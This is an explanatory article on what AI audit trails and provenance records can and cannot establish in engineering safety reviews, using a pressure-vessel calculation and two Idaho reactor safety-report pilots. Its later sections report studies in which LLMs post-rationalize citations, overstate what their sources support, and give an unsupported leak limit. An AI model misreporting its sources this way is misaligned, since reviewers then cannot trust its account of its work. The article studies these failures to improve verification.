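# Audit trails for AI-generated engineering work: what they can and cannot guarantee in a safety review

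## What an audit trail records and what a safety reviewer needs to know

An audit trail is a time-ordered record of what people, models and tools did to produce a result. Engineers kept such records long before they used AI. For example, a drawing carries a revision number and a checker's initials, and a calculation sheet cites the code clause behind each formula. Many engineers now also use large language models (LLMs) to draft safety documents, run calculations and check design data. LLMs are AI systems that produce text, code and tool commands by predicting what comes next. The software around an LLM can log much more than a person would write down, including every document search and every command. Such logs are appearing in nuclear power, aerospace, railways and drug manufacturing, where someone has to decide whether a design is safe enough to build or use. What a log contains and what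 that decision requires overlap less than one might expect.

### How an LLM produces engineering work

An LLM generates text in small pieces, predicting each one from the text before it. This process doesn't check whether a statement is true, and false statements read as smoothly as true ones. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of 122 studies on who is accountable for LLM output, notes that unlike a database, which returns nothing when it has no matching record, an LLM returns something even when it lacks the knowledge to answer the question.

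Engineering firms reduce this problem with two additions, one of which is retrieval. Before the LLM writes, software searches a document store (design codes, material data, earlier reports) and adds the passages that best fit the request to the LLM's input. The LLM drafts from those passages and attaches source identifiers, which are codes that link a statement to a particular place in a particular version of a document.

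The other addition is a set of calculation tools. The LLM writes a command that names a tool and supplies its inputs, and the surrounding software runs the command and returns the answer to the LLM. An LLM that calls tools in a loop until it completes a task is called an agent. A conventional calculation tool always gives the same answer for the same inputs, so the arithmetic is usually the safest part of the process. The LLM still picks the formula, fills in the inputs and copies the answer into the report, and it can make an error at any of those steps.

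### What the reviewer decides

A safety reviewer decides whether the available evidence is good enough to accept a design, or whether the applicant must supply more evidence or change the design. The reviewer may work for a regulator, a certifying body or the engineering firm's own checking office. For pressure vessels in the United States, an Authorized Inspector does much of this job, and normally works for an accredited inspection agency, not the manufacturer. *Equivalent Safety Evaluation of the 2021 Edition* (Lower, Oland and Rose, 2022) lists the Inspector's duties, which include verifying that the design calculations are available, that the materials comply, and that the required weld examinations took place with acceptable results. The Inspector also witnesses the pressure test and signs a certificate.

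Engineers divide checking into verification and validation. Verification means checking that a piece of work meets its stated requirements, such as whether a vessel wall satisfies the code's thickness formula at a stated pressure. Validation means checking that the requirements and the finished product suit the real purpose, such as whether the stated pressure covers the pressures the vessel will be exposed to in the plant. (Usage varies a little. In computer simulation, verification means checking that the program solves its equations correctly, and validation means comparing the results with experiment.) Both need a method that can give a negative result, so a verified claim is a statement about the design that someone has checked by a method able to show it false.

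### What a typical record contains

A provenance record is data attached to a result that identifies the sources, inputs, model and tools used to produce it. Chaturvedi and colleagues say the record for a single LLM output usually contains the model version, the prompt (the instructions and material given to the model), the retrieved documents, the configuration and some measure of uncertainty. They found no standard format for such records, so one supplier's log may lack fields that another's includes.

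In engineering use a record will typically hold these:

- source identifiers, with the edition or revision of each document
- the model version and the prompt version
- a confidence score, a number meant to express how likely the output is to be right
- an execution log, in which the surrounding software writes down the commands that ran and what they returned
- approvals, with a name, a date and the version that the person approved

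The audit trail includes version fields because suppliers update models after release and the firms that deploy them change prompts and document stores. The system a reviewer examined one week may therefore differ from the one that produces a report the next. Confidence scores need separate evidence that they are calibrated, meaning that they match the share of outputs that turn out to be right.

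### Five questions

A reviewer who receives such a record can put five questions to it:

1. Is the record complete and unaltered? A missing entry or a later edit can hide a failed run or a substituted document. Tamper-evident storage, which makes later edits detectable, helps here and with none of the other four questions.
2. Do the entries match what really happened? An entry for a completed check carries weight if the software that ran the check wrote it. It carries much less if the LLM wrote it as part of its own account of the work.
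3. Does the cited passage support the statement that cites it? The document may exist and contain nothing of the kind.
4. Is the source correct, and does it apply to this design? A passage can support the statement fully and still come from a superseded edition, or concern a different steel.
5. Is the claim about the design true?

Answering yes to one of these questions does not assure the reviewer that the answer to the next is also yes. A design can also be sound even if its record is a mess, but then the reviewer cannot learn from the record that the design is sound.

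### A worked example: the wall of a pressure vessel

Suppose an engineer asks an agent for the minimum wall thickness of a cylindrical steel vessel with a welded seam along its length. The vessel will hold a pressure of 2 MPa, about twenty times atmospheric pressure, and has an inside radius of 500 mm. The governing rules are in Section VIII, Division 1 of the Boiler and Pressure Vessel Code, which the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) publishes. Livingston and Scavuzzo (2000), in *Pressure Vessels*, give its formula for a cylindrical shell:

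t = PR / (SE − 0.6P)

Here t is the minimum thickness, P the design pressure, R the inside radius, S the allowable stress of the steel and E the weld joint efficiency. Internal pressure tends to split a cylinder along its length, and the stress that resists the split is roughly PR/t. Setting that stress equal to S gives t = PR/S. The term 0.6P corrects for wall thickness, and E lowers the allowable stress to account for the weld.

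The stress value leaves a margin below the steel's strength. The US Department of Energy's *Assessment of Equivalency Pressure Vessels* (2024) gives the Division 1 limits as 1/3.5 of the steel's ultimate strength (the stress at which it breaks) and, for most steels, 1/1.5 of its yield strength (the stress at which it deforms permanently). The lower limit applies, which is 138 MPa for a common vessel steel with an ultimate strength of 70,000 psi (483 MPa).

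Unlike S, which describes the steel, E depends on the weld and its inspection. Paragraph UW-12 of the code lists values of E from 1.0 down to 0.45, depending on the type of weld and how much of it the manufacturer examines by radiography, which uses X-rays or gamma rays to reveal hidden flaws in the metal. Hexagon's *Joint Efficiency for Longitudinal Seams*, a help page for vessel design software, lists the three values designers usually choose between and describes E as a measure of the quality of inspection on the seam. Livingston and Scavuzzo also tie the factor to examination during construction. E = 1.0 is therefore a commitment about work that nobody has done yet when the calculation runs.

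The choice changes the wall considerably:

| Radiography of the seam | E | Calculation | Minimum wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 1.00 | 1000 / (138.0 − 1.2) | 7.31 mm |
| Spot (samples only) | 0.85 | 1000 / (117.3 − 1.2) | 8.61 mm |
| None | 0.70 | 1000 / (96.6 − 1.2) | 10.48 mm |

Now suppose that the agent returns 7.31 mm with the following record.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Formula | ASME Section VIII, Division 1, paragraph UG-27, current edition |
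| Allowable stress | ASME Section II, Part D, stress table, 138 MPa |
| Joint efficiency | ASME Section VIII, Division 1, table UW-12, E = 1.0 |
| Model and prompt | Version numbers of both |
| Execution log | Inputs 2 MPa, 500 mm, 138 MPa and 1.0; tool returned 7.31 mm |
| Confidence score | 0.97 |
| Approval | "Checked", with an engineer's name and the date |

We can assume that the record is complete and unaltered, and that the tool ran exactly as logged. The citations are also correct, since the formula is in UG-27, the stress table gives 138 MPa, and UW-12 contains the value 1.0.

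Checking whether the sources apply to this vessel takes more work, but the record supports some of it well. The allowable stress depends partly on the edition of the code. When Yukawa (1990) described the same part of the code in *Guidelines for Pressure Vessel Safety Assessment*, the limit was one quarter of tensile strength, which would put the allowable stress at 121 MPa and the wall at 8.37 mm. The allowable stress also depends on temperature. A table in Livingston and Scavuzzo shows it falling from 16,600 psi at 700 °F to 12,000 psi at 900 °F for one common plate steel. If the record identifies the source by edition, table and row, a reviewer who also has the vessel's design temperature can catch either kind of mistake in a minute or two.

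The reviewer cannot, however, confirm the joint efficiency from the record alone. The identifier leads to the right table in the right edition, which gives E = 1.0 on condition of full radiography. This seam's radiography depends on the fabrication drawing and the inspection plan, but the agent never retrieved either document, and no field in the record refers to them. If the workshop plans only spot radiography, E falls to 0.85, the code requires 8.61 mm, and the approved 7.31 mm wall is 15% too thin. At that efficiency, the wall qualifies for only 1.70 MPa.

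Such a vessel would probably not burst at 2 MPa, because the allowable stress is far below the breaking stress. Yukawa lists welds among the things that reduce that margin, which is why the code has rules for them. The owner would still be running the vessel with less margin than the code requires, without knowing it.

The Inspector has to verify that the required weld examinations took place, and an alert one might still notice a mismatch by comparing the inspection plan with the value of E in the calculation. A guide that ASME publishes with the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors also warns manufacturers against data reports that imply a vessel meets all the code's requirements when it does not. These safeguards work only if a person connects the calculation to the inspection plan. The duty on calculations, as Lower and colleagues list it, is to verify that they are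 "available", and the agent's calculation meets that requirement even if nobody compares it with the plan.

Full radiography would settle the value of E but leave other parts of the claim open. The formula covers only internal pressure. According to the US Department of Energy, the code lists other loads that a designer must consider, such as wind, earthquakes and repeated pressure cycles, but leaves the owner and designer to define them. The code also requires the design pressure to cover the most severe combination of pressure and temperature in normal operation, including the weight of the liquid inside. Checking whether 2 MPa does so is part of validation and requires someone who knows the plant.

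### A recorded step and a verified claim

The vessel record contains many recorded steps and very few verified claims. "The tool returned 7.31 mm" is a recorded step because it reports an event. "A 7.31 mm wall meets the code" is a claim about the design, and it becomes a verified claim only after a check that could have shown it false. To check the joint efficiency, a reviewer looks in the inspection plan for full radiography of the seam before fabrication. After welding, the Inspector confirms that the radiographs exist and are acceptable.

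Independent verification, a check that does not rely on the work under review, has to cover the inputs as well as the arithmetic. A second engineer or a second LLM that repeats the calculation with the same four inputs will get 7.31 mm again, whether or not those inputs are correct.

Chaturvedi and colleagues write that "a log records production without establishing correctness". Their reason is that logs, filters and uncertainty measures all work on the surface of an output, so a confident error passes a confidence threshold. The score of 0.97 illustrates this. Some systems estimate confidence by generating several answers and measuring how well they agree, but ten answers that all assume full radiography will agree perfectly even if that assumption is wrong.

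The same review sorts accountability mechanisms into four layers: the origin of the model, the application around it, human oversight, and governance and redress. Execution logs belong to the application layer. Approvals belong to human oversight, where the review distinguishes ceremonial sign-off from active examination of the evidence. The word "Checked" in the vessel record could mean either. The scheme assumes that a person sees each output before anyone acts on it, but an AI agent may complete an action before anyone reviews it, so the record has to cover actions as well as text. The four layers are a synthesis of published work, and nobody has yet tested them in a working deployment, but the distinction between how an output was produced and whether it is correct does not depend on them.

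One remedy is to record each value's status alongside it. Ji (2026), in *AI as Consumer and Participant*, takes an example from the specification of SysML v2, a standard language for describing engineered systems in a form that software can read. The example requires a vehicle to stop from 100 km/h within 10 m on a poor road, and a formal link declares that the vehicle satisfies the requirement. Stopping in that distance takes a deceleration of about 3.9 g, which is more than tyres can deliver on any surface. When Ji asked Claude, Anthropic's LLM, about the example, it detected the impossibility, but only by drawing on its training. The engineering record did not show how the 10 m figure was derived or whether it was a target or a tested result. Ji proposes that such a record should state that satisfaction is "claimed, not verified". The same label would suit E = 1.0 in the vessel record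 until someone cites the inspection plan.

Qian and Ge (2026), in *From Output Quality to Auditability*, go further and restructure the whole output as a graph. The graph contains claims, evidence, typed links between them (such as "supports" or "contradicts"), dependencies among claims, process traces, and the effort needed for checking. In their example, an AI research report gives a score of 58.1 on a mathematics test against a baseline of 52.3, a gain of 5.8 points. Both scores are accurate, but they come from different versions of the test data, so the gain is meaningless. Rerunning the new method would produce 58.1 again and leave the fault undetected. A reviewer can use the graph to see that the gain depends on both scores, compare the data versions, and find the mismatch in about three seconds, while a rerun would take some 40 minutes of computing. The figures are invented, and the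 paper sets out a research agenda without reporting a working system.

For the vessel, the claim that a 7.31 mm wall is enough depends on the claim that the seam will receive full radiography, which has no evidence attached. In a graph, this second claim would visibly lack a link to evidence. The engineer could then add a reference to the inspection plan, or set the joint factor E to 0.70, which assumes no radiography, and accept a 10.48 mm wall.

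But if the LLM builds the graph and never writes down the radiography claim, no gap appears. Qian and Ge acknowledge that extracted claims can lose context and that evidence links can be wrong, and they call the graph "deliberately not a guarantee of truth". They recommend that auditors declare before the audit which property they are checking and what evidence they will admit. For pressure vessels, an engineer could write a one-line rule that any joint efficiency above 0.70 needs a reference to the inspection plan. Software could then reject the 7.31 mm record automatically, but only because somebody who understood welds had decided beforehand what the record must contain.

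## Source identifiers: drafting a research reactor's safety report

In the vessel example, every source identifier was correct, yet the wall could still be too thin. A real licensing task gives a better idea of how useful such identifiers are. Idaho National Laboratory has built a drafting system around them, and *From Data to Evidence* (Mandelli, Wang and O’Reara) describes how it drafted a safety analysis report for the AGN-201M, a small research reactor at Idaho State University. An applicant uses such a report to show a regulator that a plant is safe. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sets out the format and content in a guide called NUREG-1537.

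Every factual claim in the safety report needs a traceable source. A value such as the rated power has to be the same in every chapter, because a mismatch leads the NRC to request more information, which delays the licence. Each section also has to cover the topics that NUREG-1537 lists for it. An LLM alone meets these requirements poorly, so Mandelli and colleagues adopted the principle that the "evidence chain is authoritative, not the LLM". The LLM puts into words what the system has found in the reactor's own documents.

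### From source document to cited sentence

The system first splits each document into passages at its headings, rather than after a fixed number of words, so that a paragraph on one subject stays whole. It stores tables and figure captions as separate passages. Each passage receives a provenance record, which stays attached to it through to the draft.

| Field | Use to a reviewer |
|---|---|
| Document name and file path | Finding the document |
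| Page number and section title | Finding the place in the document |
| Ingestion timestamp | Seeing when the system read the document |
| Content hash | Checking that the content has not changed since then |

A content hash is a short code that software calculates from a piece of content. Changing even one character changes the code, so a reviewer can detect an edit by recalculating the hash. RAND's *Data Provenance*, part of a guide to AI security, includes hashing among the methods for checking a document's integrity. A hash does not reveal mistakes made before it was calculated. Some of the reactor's documents are scans, and if the software misreads a digit on a scanned page, the passage will contain the wrong digit but still have a valid record. Where a vision model is available, the system also stores an AI-written description of each figure, with the same kind of record as a paragraph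 from the original document. A sentence in the draft can therefore cite a real page but be based on a model's description of a diagram.

A registry marks the latest version of each document as active, older versions as superseded, and outside guidance as reference. Retrieval prioritizes active documents and uses superseded ones only when the active ones do not supply enough evidence. This helps with out-of-date sources, but because the registry labels whole documents, it does not catch an old number repeated in an active one.

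To draft a section, the system runs two searches. The semantic search uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, and finds the passages whose numbers are closest to those of the query. It can match "primary coolant pressure" to a passage about "reactor coolant system operating conditions". The keyword search looks for exact terms, such as the number of a regulation. The system then merges the two ranked lists by giving each passage a score:

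score = 1.0 / (61 + semantic rank) + 1.5 / (61 + keyword rank)

Ranks here count from zero. For example, a passage of general guidance that comes first in the keyword search and third in the semantic search scores 1.5/61 + 1/63 = 0.0405. A page from the reactor's own fuel specification that comes fourth and second scores 1.5/64 + 1/62 = 0.0396, so the guidance ranks higher. The formula uses only positions in the two lists, so it does not account for which reactor a passage describes, and it produces a top-ranked passage even if nothing in the store answers the query.

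Before the LLM writes anything, the system therefore checks whether the passages cover each required topic. It measures the similarity between topic and passage and applies a threshold that depends on the type of topic: 0.40 for a system description, 0.35 for a parameter value, 0.30 for a design basis and 0.20 for an analysis result. Oddly, analysis results have the lowest threshold, although much of a safety case depends on them. An analyst sees which topics lack an adequate passage and can add documents before drafting starts.

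The LLM then receives the best passages in a single package, along with their records and some related facts, such as the standards and components they mention. It cannot search for anything else. Its instructions require it to cite a specific passage for every factual claim. The system keeps the cited text as the audit record and makes a copy without citations for easier reading. If the package does not cover a required topic, the LLM must insert a gap marker, a fixed phrase stating that the information is not available. The system collects these markers into a list for the licensing team.

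Three checks follow:

- **Similarity check.** The system compares each sentence with every passage in the package and flags the sentence if its highest similarity score is below 0.30. A person then decides what to do, since introductory sentences often match no passage.
- **Second LLM.** An optional judge reads the flagged sentences and records whether the passages contradict them or fail to support them.
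- **Conflict scan.** After all sections are complete, software looks for quantities with units and flags any parameter that has different values in different sections.

None of these checks compares a sentence with the passage it cites. The similarity check accepts a match with any passage in the package, so a sentence can cite the wrong passage and still pass. The requirement to cite is also only an instruction to the LLM, and Mandelli and colleagues describe no step that rejects a sentence without a citation.

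### What the pilot produced

The team collected about 140 documents and sorted them into three tiers. The top tier held the reactor's licence conditions, its technical specifications and the 2024 amendment to its safety report. The second held safety reports from 2003 and 2021, fuel reports and operating manuals, and the third held NRC guidance and industry standards. Processing the documents took about 20 minutes and produced about 3,800 passages.

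NUREG-1537 called for 53 sections. Six concerned systems the AGN-201M does not have, such as emergency core cooling, so the system filled these with a short statement that the section does not apply. The LLM drafted the other 47 in about 90 minutes. It inserted 201 gap markers across 28 sections.

A review of the draft found that three sections repeated themselves, one for more than 180,000 characters, because the LLM got stuck producing gap markers. The section on reactor control failed because its evidence package took up 30,499 of the 32,768 tokens (word pieces) that the LLM could handle, which left little room for an answer. Mandelli and colleagues do not name the LLM, but this limit is small for 2026, and a newer model would probably have had enough room. The review also found six unsupported claims about systems the reactor lacks, and factual errors about its fuel in two sections.

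The conflict scan found three inconsistencies. The rated thermal power differed between Chapters 4 and 13 because one source cited a limit from before an amendment. Two sections gave coolant flow rates for different measurement conditions. Chapters 4 and 14 gave different values for the core's excess reactivity, which is how far the core could exceed what a steady chain reaction needs. The team resolved all three within a working day. The scan compares values as text, so it would report 500 psi and 3.45 MPa as a conflict although they are the same pressure. Such false alarms do little harm. The scan cannot find a wrong value that appears identically in every chapter, which is a more serious problem.

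The team then redrafted nine sections after changing settings but no code. It limited output length, cut the passages for the reactor control section from 16 to 4, and rewrote the search hint for the fuel. Cutting the passages let the section run but left the LLM with a quarter of the evidence, and a reader of the citations would not see what was missing. Mandelli and colleagues report that all nine redrafts succeeded and that no unsupported claims remained.

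Some of these figures are hard to interpret. The results table lists four critical factual errors, but the text describes only two, in separate sections. If the table is right, two errors go undescribed. The paper says that not-applicable statements handled six sections without the LLM, but later attributes the six unsupported claims to those sections not having such statements yet. These may be two different groups of sections, or the paper may have mixed results from before and after the correction. The knowledge graph should have one node for each document, but it has 28 document nodes for about 140 documents.

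The most important figure is the zero for remaining unsupported claims, but the paper does not identify who or what made that judgement. It could have been the similarity check, the second LLM or a person who knows the reactor. The paper also does not report whether the optional second LLM was run. If the zero came from the similarity check, it means only that every sentence resembled some passage. The zero is listed with the results for the redrafts, so it may cover nine sections rather than all 47.

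### Why the checks could miss the fuel error

One section of the draft described the reactor's fuel as highly enriched uranium. The AGN-201M uses low-enriched uranium, which by convention contains less than 20% uranium-235. Another section left out the fuel's unusual composition, uranium dioxide dispersed in polyethylene. According to Mandelli and colleagues, retrieval had returned general NRC guidance for other types of reactor, and the instructions for these sections were not specific enough to prevent this. The reactor's own fuel reports were in the second tier, which holds versions the registry marks as superseded. This may have lowered their ranking, though Mandelli and colleagues do not discuss it.

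Of the five questions, the failure comes at whether the source applies to this design. Nothing suggests that anyone altered the record, and the software that assembled the evidence package tracked which passages it contained. If the sentence cited the guidance, the guidance probably did mention highly enriched fuel, so the passage would support the sentence. The guidance may be correct about other reactors, and a reviewer who followed the citation would find a real NRC document with matching words.

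The similarity check was unlikely to help because embedding models are trained to place texts on the same topic close together. The check calculates the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and close to 0 if they have little in common. "The reactor uses highly enriched uranium" and "the reactor uses low-enriched uranium" share their topic, grammar and nearly all their words, so their embeddings will be close.

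Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, measured this effect with plain negation. In one example, Cao used nine embedding models to compare the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a paraphrase and with its negation. The paraphrase scored between 0.82 and 0.95, and the negation between 0.93 and 0.97. The negation scored higher than the paraphrase in eight models and tied with it in the ninth. Across a larger set of sentences, every model Cao tested gave a sentence and its negation a similarity between 0.6 and 1. Most models also gave scores between 0.2 and 0.8 to pairs that human raters considered very dissimilar.

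A threshold of 0.30 is low by comparison. Mandelli and colleagues do not name their embedding model, and they set the threshold by trial on this reactor's documents, so Cao's numbers do not apply exactly. But a negated sentence would easily score above 0.30 with any of Cao's models. The check can catch a sentence on a subject that no passage mentions, which is useful, but it does not show whether the sentence is right.

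An LLM judge does better than a similarity check because it can compare what two texts assert. Sinha (2025), in *The Semantic Illusion*, set a similarity check to catch about 95% of the unsupported answers in a collection written by ChatGPT. At that setting, the check also flagged every supported answer, although similarity had worked perfectly on an easier test in which the wrong answers came from other questions. GPT-4o-mini, as the judge, wrongly flagged only 7% of the supported answers but caught only 67% of the unsupported ones. These are old models, and a newer judge would probably catch more. In the pilot, however, the judge receives only the sentences that the similarity check has flagged, so a better judge would not have helped if the fuel sentence passed that check.

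Having the judge read every sentence alongside its cited passage would close this gap and take little work, since there are only 47 sections. The judge would also need to know which reactor the report is about. Otherwise, it would confirm that the guidance mentions highly enriched fuel without checking whether the guidance applies to this reactor. A simpler rule could use the version labels the system already stores. A statement about this reactor's design should cite at least one document about this reactor, and software could flag any that cites only general guidance.

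The team instead rewrote the search hint to point to the reactor's low-enriched fuel specifications. That worked, but whoever wrote the hint had to know already that the fuel was low-enriched. The team also tested the new settings on sections that had failed before, so the nine successful redrafts show that it could remove errors it had found, but not how many errors a fresh set of sections would contain.

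### Passages given, cited and used

A citation can mislead even when it leads to a suitable document. A reviewer may assume that the LLM took the statement from the cited passage, but a record would have to distinguish three things:

- the passages that the software gave to the LLM
- the passages that the LLM cited
- the passages that determined the answer, meaning that the LLM would have written something else without them

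Software can log exactly what it gave to the LLM, but the LLM chooses the citations, so they are a self-report of which sources it used. The pilot's record has no field for the passages that determined a sentence. There may be no such passages, since an LLM can also write a statement from what it learned in training.

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, describe this difference as one between correct and faithful citations. A citation is correct if the passage supports the statement, and faithful if the passage also causally influenced the statement. An LLM can name Berlin as the capital of Germany from its training data, then search for a passage to cite. If the passage agrees, the citation is correct but unfaithful, and the reader sees the same text as in the faithful case.

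To find out how often this happens, they tested Command R+, an LLM that Cohere trained to write answers with citations. The LLM first answered real search queries, using five Wikipedia passages for each. The researchers then copied a few words of its answer, such as "Emperor penguin", onto the end of a different passage and asked again. The added words support nothing on their own, so an LLM that cites the altered passage is probably just matching words. Command R+ cited the altered passage in 12% of cases when it came from a random document, 57% when it was a relevant passage that the LLM had not cited the first time, and 55% when the answer had already cited it for another statement.

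*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) repeated the test with a control that the original lacked. It measured how often the LLM cited the same passage without the added words and subtracted that rate. The correction matters most for passages that the answer already cites elsewhere. The LLM cited such passages somewhere in the new answer 79% to 90% of the time with the added words and 100% of the time without them, so the high rate does not show that the added words caused the citations. The 55% for Command R+ therefore calls for some caution. For relevant passages that the LLM had ignored, the control rate is zero by design, so the whole measured effect comes from the added words.

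Khan and Bhuyan used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, and three search agents that other groups had trained from it by rewarding correct answers. In one case the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers then pasted four words of that answer into the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but now cited the cartoon, although the article about Ledger was still available. Such switches affected 9.1% to 14.8% of the model's claims on three sets of Wikipedia questions, and 2.9% on a set based on web pages. The three search agents did about as badly as the original model, so rewarding correct answers apparently does not make a model's citations more reliable.

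Both experiments used models well behind the current leaders, so their rates are not estimates for a newer system. A safety reviewer also may not need faithful citations. If the cited passage supports the claim and applies to the reactor, the reviewer has the evidence, wherever the LLM got the idea. Mandelli and colleagues take this view, and they ask reviewers to audit the evidence without claiming that anyone can audit the LLM's reasoning.

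That is reasonable for a first review, but it causes trouble when a source changes. Suppose a fuel report turns out to contain an error, and the licensing team searches the draft for every sentence that cites it. The search will miss any sentence that took its value from the fuel report but cites the technical specifications. The team can test for this by removing or changing a passage and generating the section again. If a sentence stays the same after the passage it cites is removed, its content came from something else.

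### How often cited sources support the claims

Several recent tests check only whether the cited source supports the claim, without examining causes. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) gave research questions to 14 LLMs with web search. Software extracted each claim with its citation and fetched the cited page, and another LLM judged whether the page supported the claim. The team had adjusted this judge by reviewing 50 to 100 of its verdicts by hand. For the leading commercial models, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% of the pages were on the right topic, but the pages supported only 39% (GPT-5 Mini) to 77% (Claude Opus 4.5) of the claims.

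Longer searches made this worse. When GPT-5.4 could make only two tool calls, 79% of its cited claims passed, but with 150 calls only 17% did. Claude Opus 4.6's pass rate fell from 80% to 58%. The shares of working links and relevant pages stayed above 92% throughout, so a reviewer who only glanced at the sources would not have noticed the decline.

Human experts reached a milder result on easier questions. In *Comparison of ChatGPT-Generated Patient Information on Testicular Cancer Across Two Assessment Periods*, Ekenci and Altan (2026) put the same 61 questions to ChatGPT-4o in December 2024 and to GPT-5.6 Luna in August 2026. Two urologists checked the sources. The share from reputable publishers rose from 77.4% to 96.9%, but the share that fully supported the claims rose only from 80.1% to 86.4%, a change of borderline statistical significance. ChatGPT gave its references only when the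 researchers asked for them after it had answered, so they could not have shaped the answers in the way a reader might assume, though most of them supported the claims.

Measured citation accuracy and quality depend heavily on the test. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites one earlier benchmark with citation accuracy between 78% and 94%, and another in which the best system scored only 65% for citation quality. None of these tests used reactor documents, so no single rate can be applied to a safety report. In all of them, though, a real and relevant source often failed to support the claim it was cited for.

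Newer models still have a subtler problem. They state conclusions more strongly than their sources allow. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) examined the main conclusions of research reports by seven systems. For each conclusion, one LLM agent searched the cited documents for supporting evidence and another searched them for contrary evidence or limits. A judge then scored the conclusion from 1 (faithful) to 5 (fundamentally misleading). On a set of questions about AI research, 27% of GPT-5.6 Sol's conclusions scored 3 or more, compared with 29% for GPT-5.6 Luna, 52% for Claude Opus 5.5, 60% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 93% for Google's Gemini Deep Research. These rates may be somewhat too high, because a human annotator agreed with only 62% of the judge's scores of 3 or more.

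This happens partly because the agents hardly read what they cite. Luna opened 19% of the pages it cited and relied on short search excerpts for the rest, while Sonnet 5 opened 2%. Singha Roy and colleagues then gave the models the full text of the cited documents, instructions to match the strength of each claim to the evidence, or both. The table shows the share of conclusions that still scored 3 or more.

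| Condition | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Web search only | 29% | 61% |
| Web search and instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents and instructions | 12% | 25% |

This is encouraging for the Idaho design, which also supplies text directly and instructs the LLM to stay within it. But it supplies only selected passages, so a limitation stated elsewhere in the document may never reach the LLM. Such limitations matter greatly in a safety report, where a test result may hold only up to a certain temperature and the sentence that gives the temperature may be under a different heading.

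Combining documents seems to be harder than summarizing one. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) examined three open-source research systems in which agents pass text to one another. They compared sentences from each agent with the material that agent had received. Agents that summarized one document at a time made mistakes in 0.9% to 14.9% of the sampled sentences. In Nvidia's AI-Q system, an agent that summarized all the results of a search together made mistakes in 62%. An LLM classified the sentences, and its labels matched human labels on 76% of a sample of 50. The Idaho system avoids handovers between agents, but its LLM has to combine passages from different documents, and the fuel error arose when some of those passages concerned other reactors.

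### Making uncertainty visible

Mandelli and colleagues write that no system can guarantee an error-free draft while an LLM is generating the text, and that a reasonable goal is to make the remaining uncertainty visible so that reviewers can concentrate on it. The 201 gap markers are their best evidence for this approach. A human author who lacks information may write around the gap in fluent prose, and nobody notices until a regulator asks. In the pilot, the licensing team received a list of missing topics, so it could start looking for documents.

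For missing information, this is a good argument. The list may still be incomplete, because it includes a gap only if the LLM or the similarity check before drafting catches it. The paper does not count the gaps that the system missed or compare the draft with a human-written one. A simple experiment would be to remove the documents on ten known topics and count how many gap markers appear.

The argument is much weaker for false statements. Mandelli and colleagues say that every sentence either cites a passage or is flagged for human review, and that this limits the risk of submitting an unsupported claim. The fuel sentence could meet that condition and still be wrong. The system had found a passage about reactor fuel, so it had no missing source to flag, and the similarity check would have no reason to flag a sentence close to that passage. A reviewer who followed the flags would have checked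 other sentences. The citation might even have made the error more convincing, since Wallat and colleagues note that citations increase readers' trust.

People appear to have found the error when they reviewed the draft after the run. Mandelli and colleagues do not say who these reviewers were or how thoroughly they checked the remaining sections, and report no separate assessment by licensing experts like those in the DOME and Gordian trials. The provenance record would have sped up the review, because a reviewer can use it to trace a doubtful sentence to a page in seconds. But somebody first had to doubt the sentence, and then compare it with the reactor's own fuel reports, which were among the documents the team had collected.

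## What expert reviewers found in AI-drafted reactor safety chapters

Unlike the AGN-201M pilot, a second project at Idaho National Laboratory showed how people who write reactor safety documents for a living judged an AI draft. In *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis*, Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues (2026) had a Microsoft tool draft a chapter about the Demonstration of Microreactor Experiments (DOME), a test building at the laboratory, and asked nuclear safety analysts to review it. DOME reuses the containment of an old experimental reactor and can host reactors of up to 20 megawatts of thermal power. The team assumed that it would host a hypothetical high-temperature gas-cooled reactor, which uses gas instead of water to carry heat out of the core.

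The chapter describes the plant and site and summarizes the safety case. It is part of a preliminary documented safety analysis, roughly the Department of Energy's (DOE's) counterpart to a safety analysis report. DOE authorizes demonstration reactors based on such documents, whereas a commercial reactor needs an NRC licence.

Microsoft was still developing the tool, which it calls the Generative AI for Permitting Solution Accelerator. One of the tool's agents coordinates others that search the documents, write the text and review it. The tool used GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, because no model newer than the GPT-4 series was approved for the government cloud that hosted it. The source documents included DOME's design descriptions, hazard evaluation and engineering calculations.

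The evaluation had three parts:

- **Model comparison.** The team gave the same prompt for one section, on the plant's major structures, to the Microsoft tool, to ChatGPT running GPT-5.2 and to Claude Sonnet 4.6.
- **Settings analysis.** The team regenerated that section with the Microsoft tool while changing one retrieval setting at a time.
- **Expert review.** The safety analysts read the whole chapter from the Microsoft tool and commented on it.

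### A leak limit nearly twice too high

A containment building holds in radioactive material if an accident releases it from the reactor. No building is perfectly airtight, so the design sets a limit on leakage, and a test checks it by pressurizing the building and measuring how much gas escapes. DOME's design document sets the limit at 5,500 cubic centimetres per second at 10 pounds per square inch above atmospheric pressure. Claude and ChatGPT both gave this figure. The Microsoft tool gave 10,500, and Sinha Roy and colleagues found no support for that number in any source document.

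A building that leaked 8,000 cubic centimetres per second would fail the real test but pass the drafted one. The rest of the sentence is correct, including the quantity, unit and test pressure, so a similarity check like the one in the AGN-201M pilot would almost certainly accept it. Few human readers would notice the error unless they knew the figure. A much simpler check would probably have caught it. Software can list every number in a draft and look for each one, with its unit, in the source passages, or in the execution log if the system calculated it.

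The team scored the three drafts from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent), with 3 meaning that a draft met minimum expectations.

| | Microsoft tool (GPT-4o) | ChatGPT (GPT-5.2) | Claude (Sonnet 4.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual correctness | 2 | 5 | 5 |
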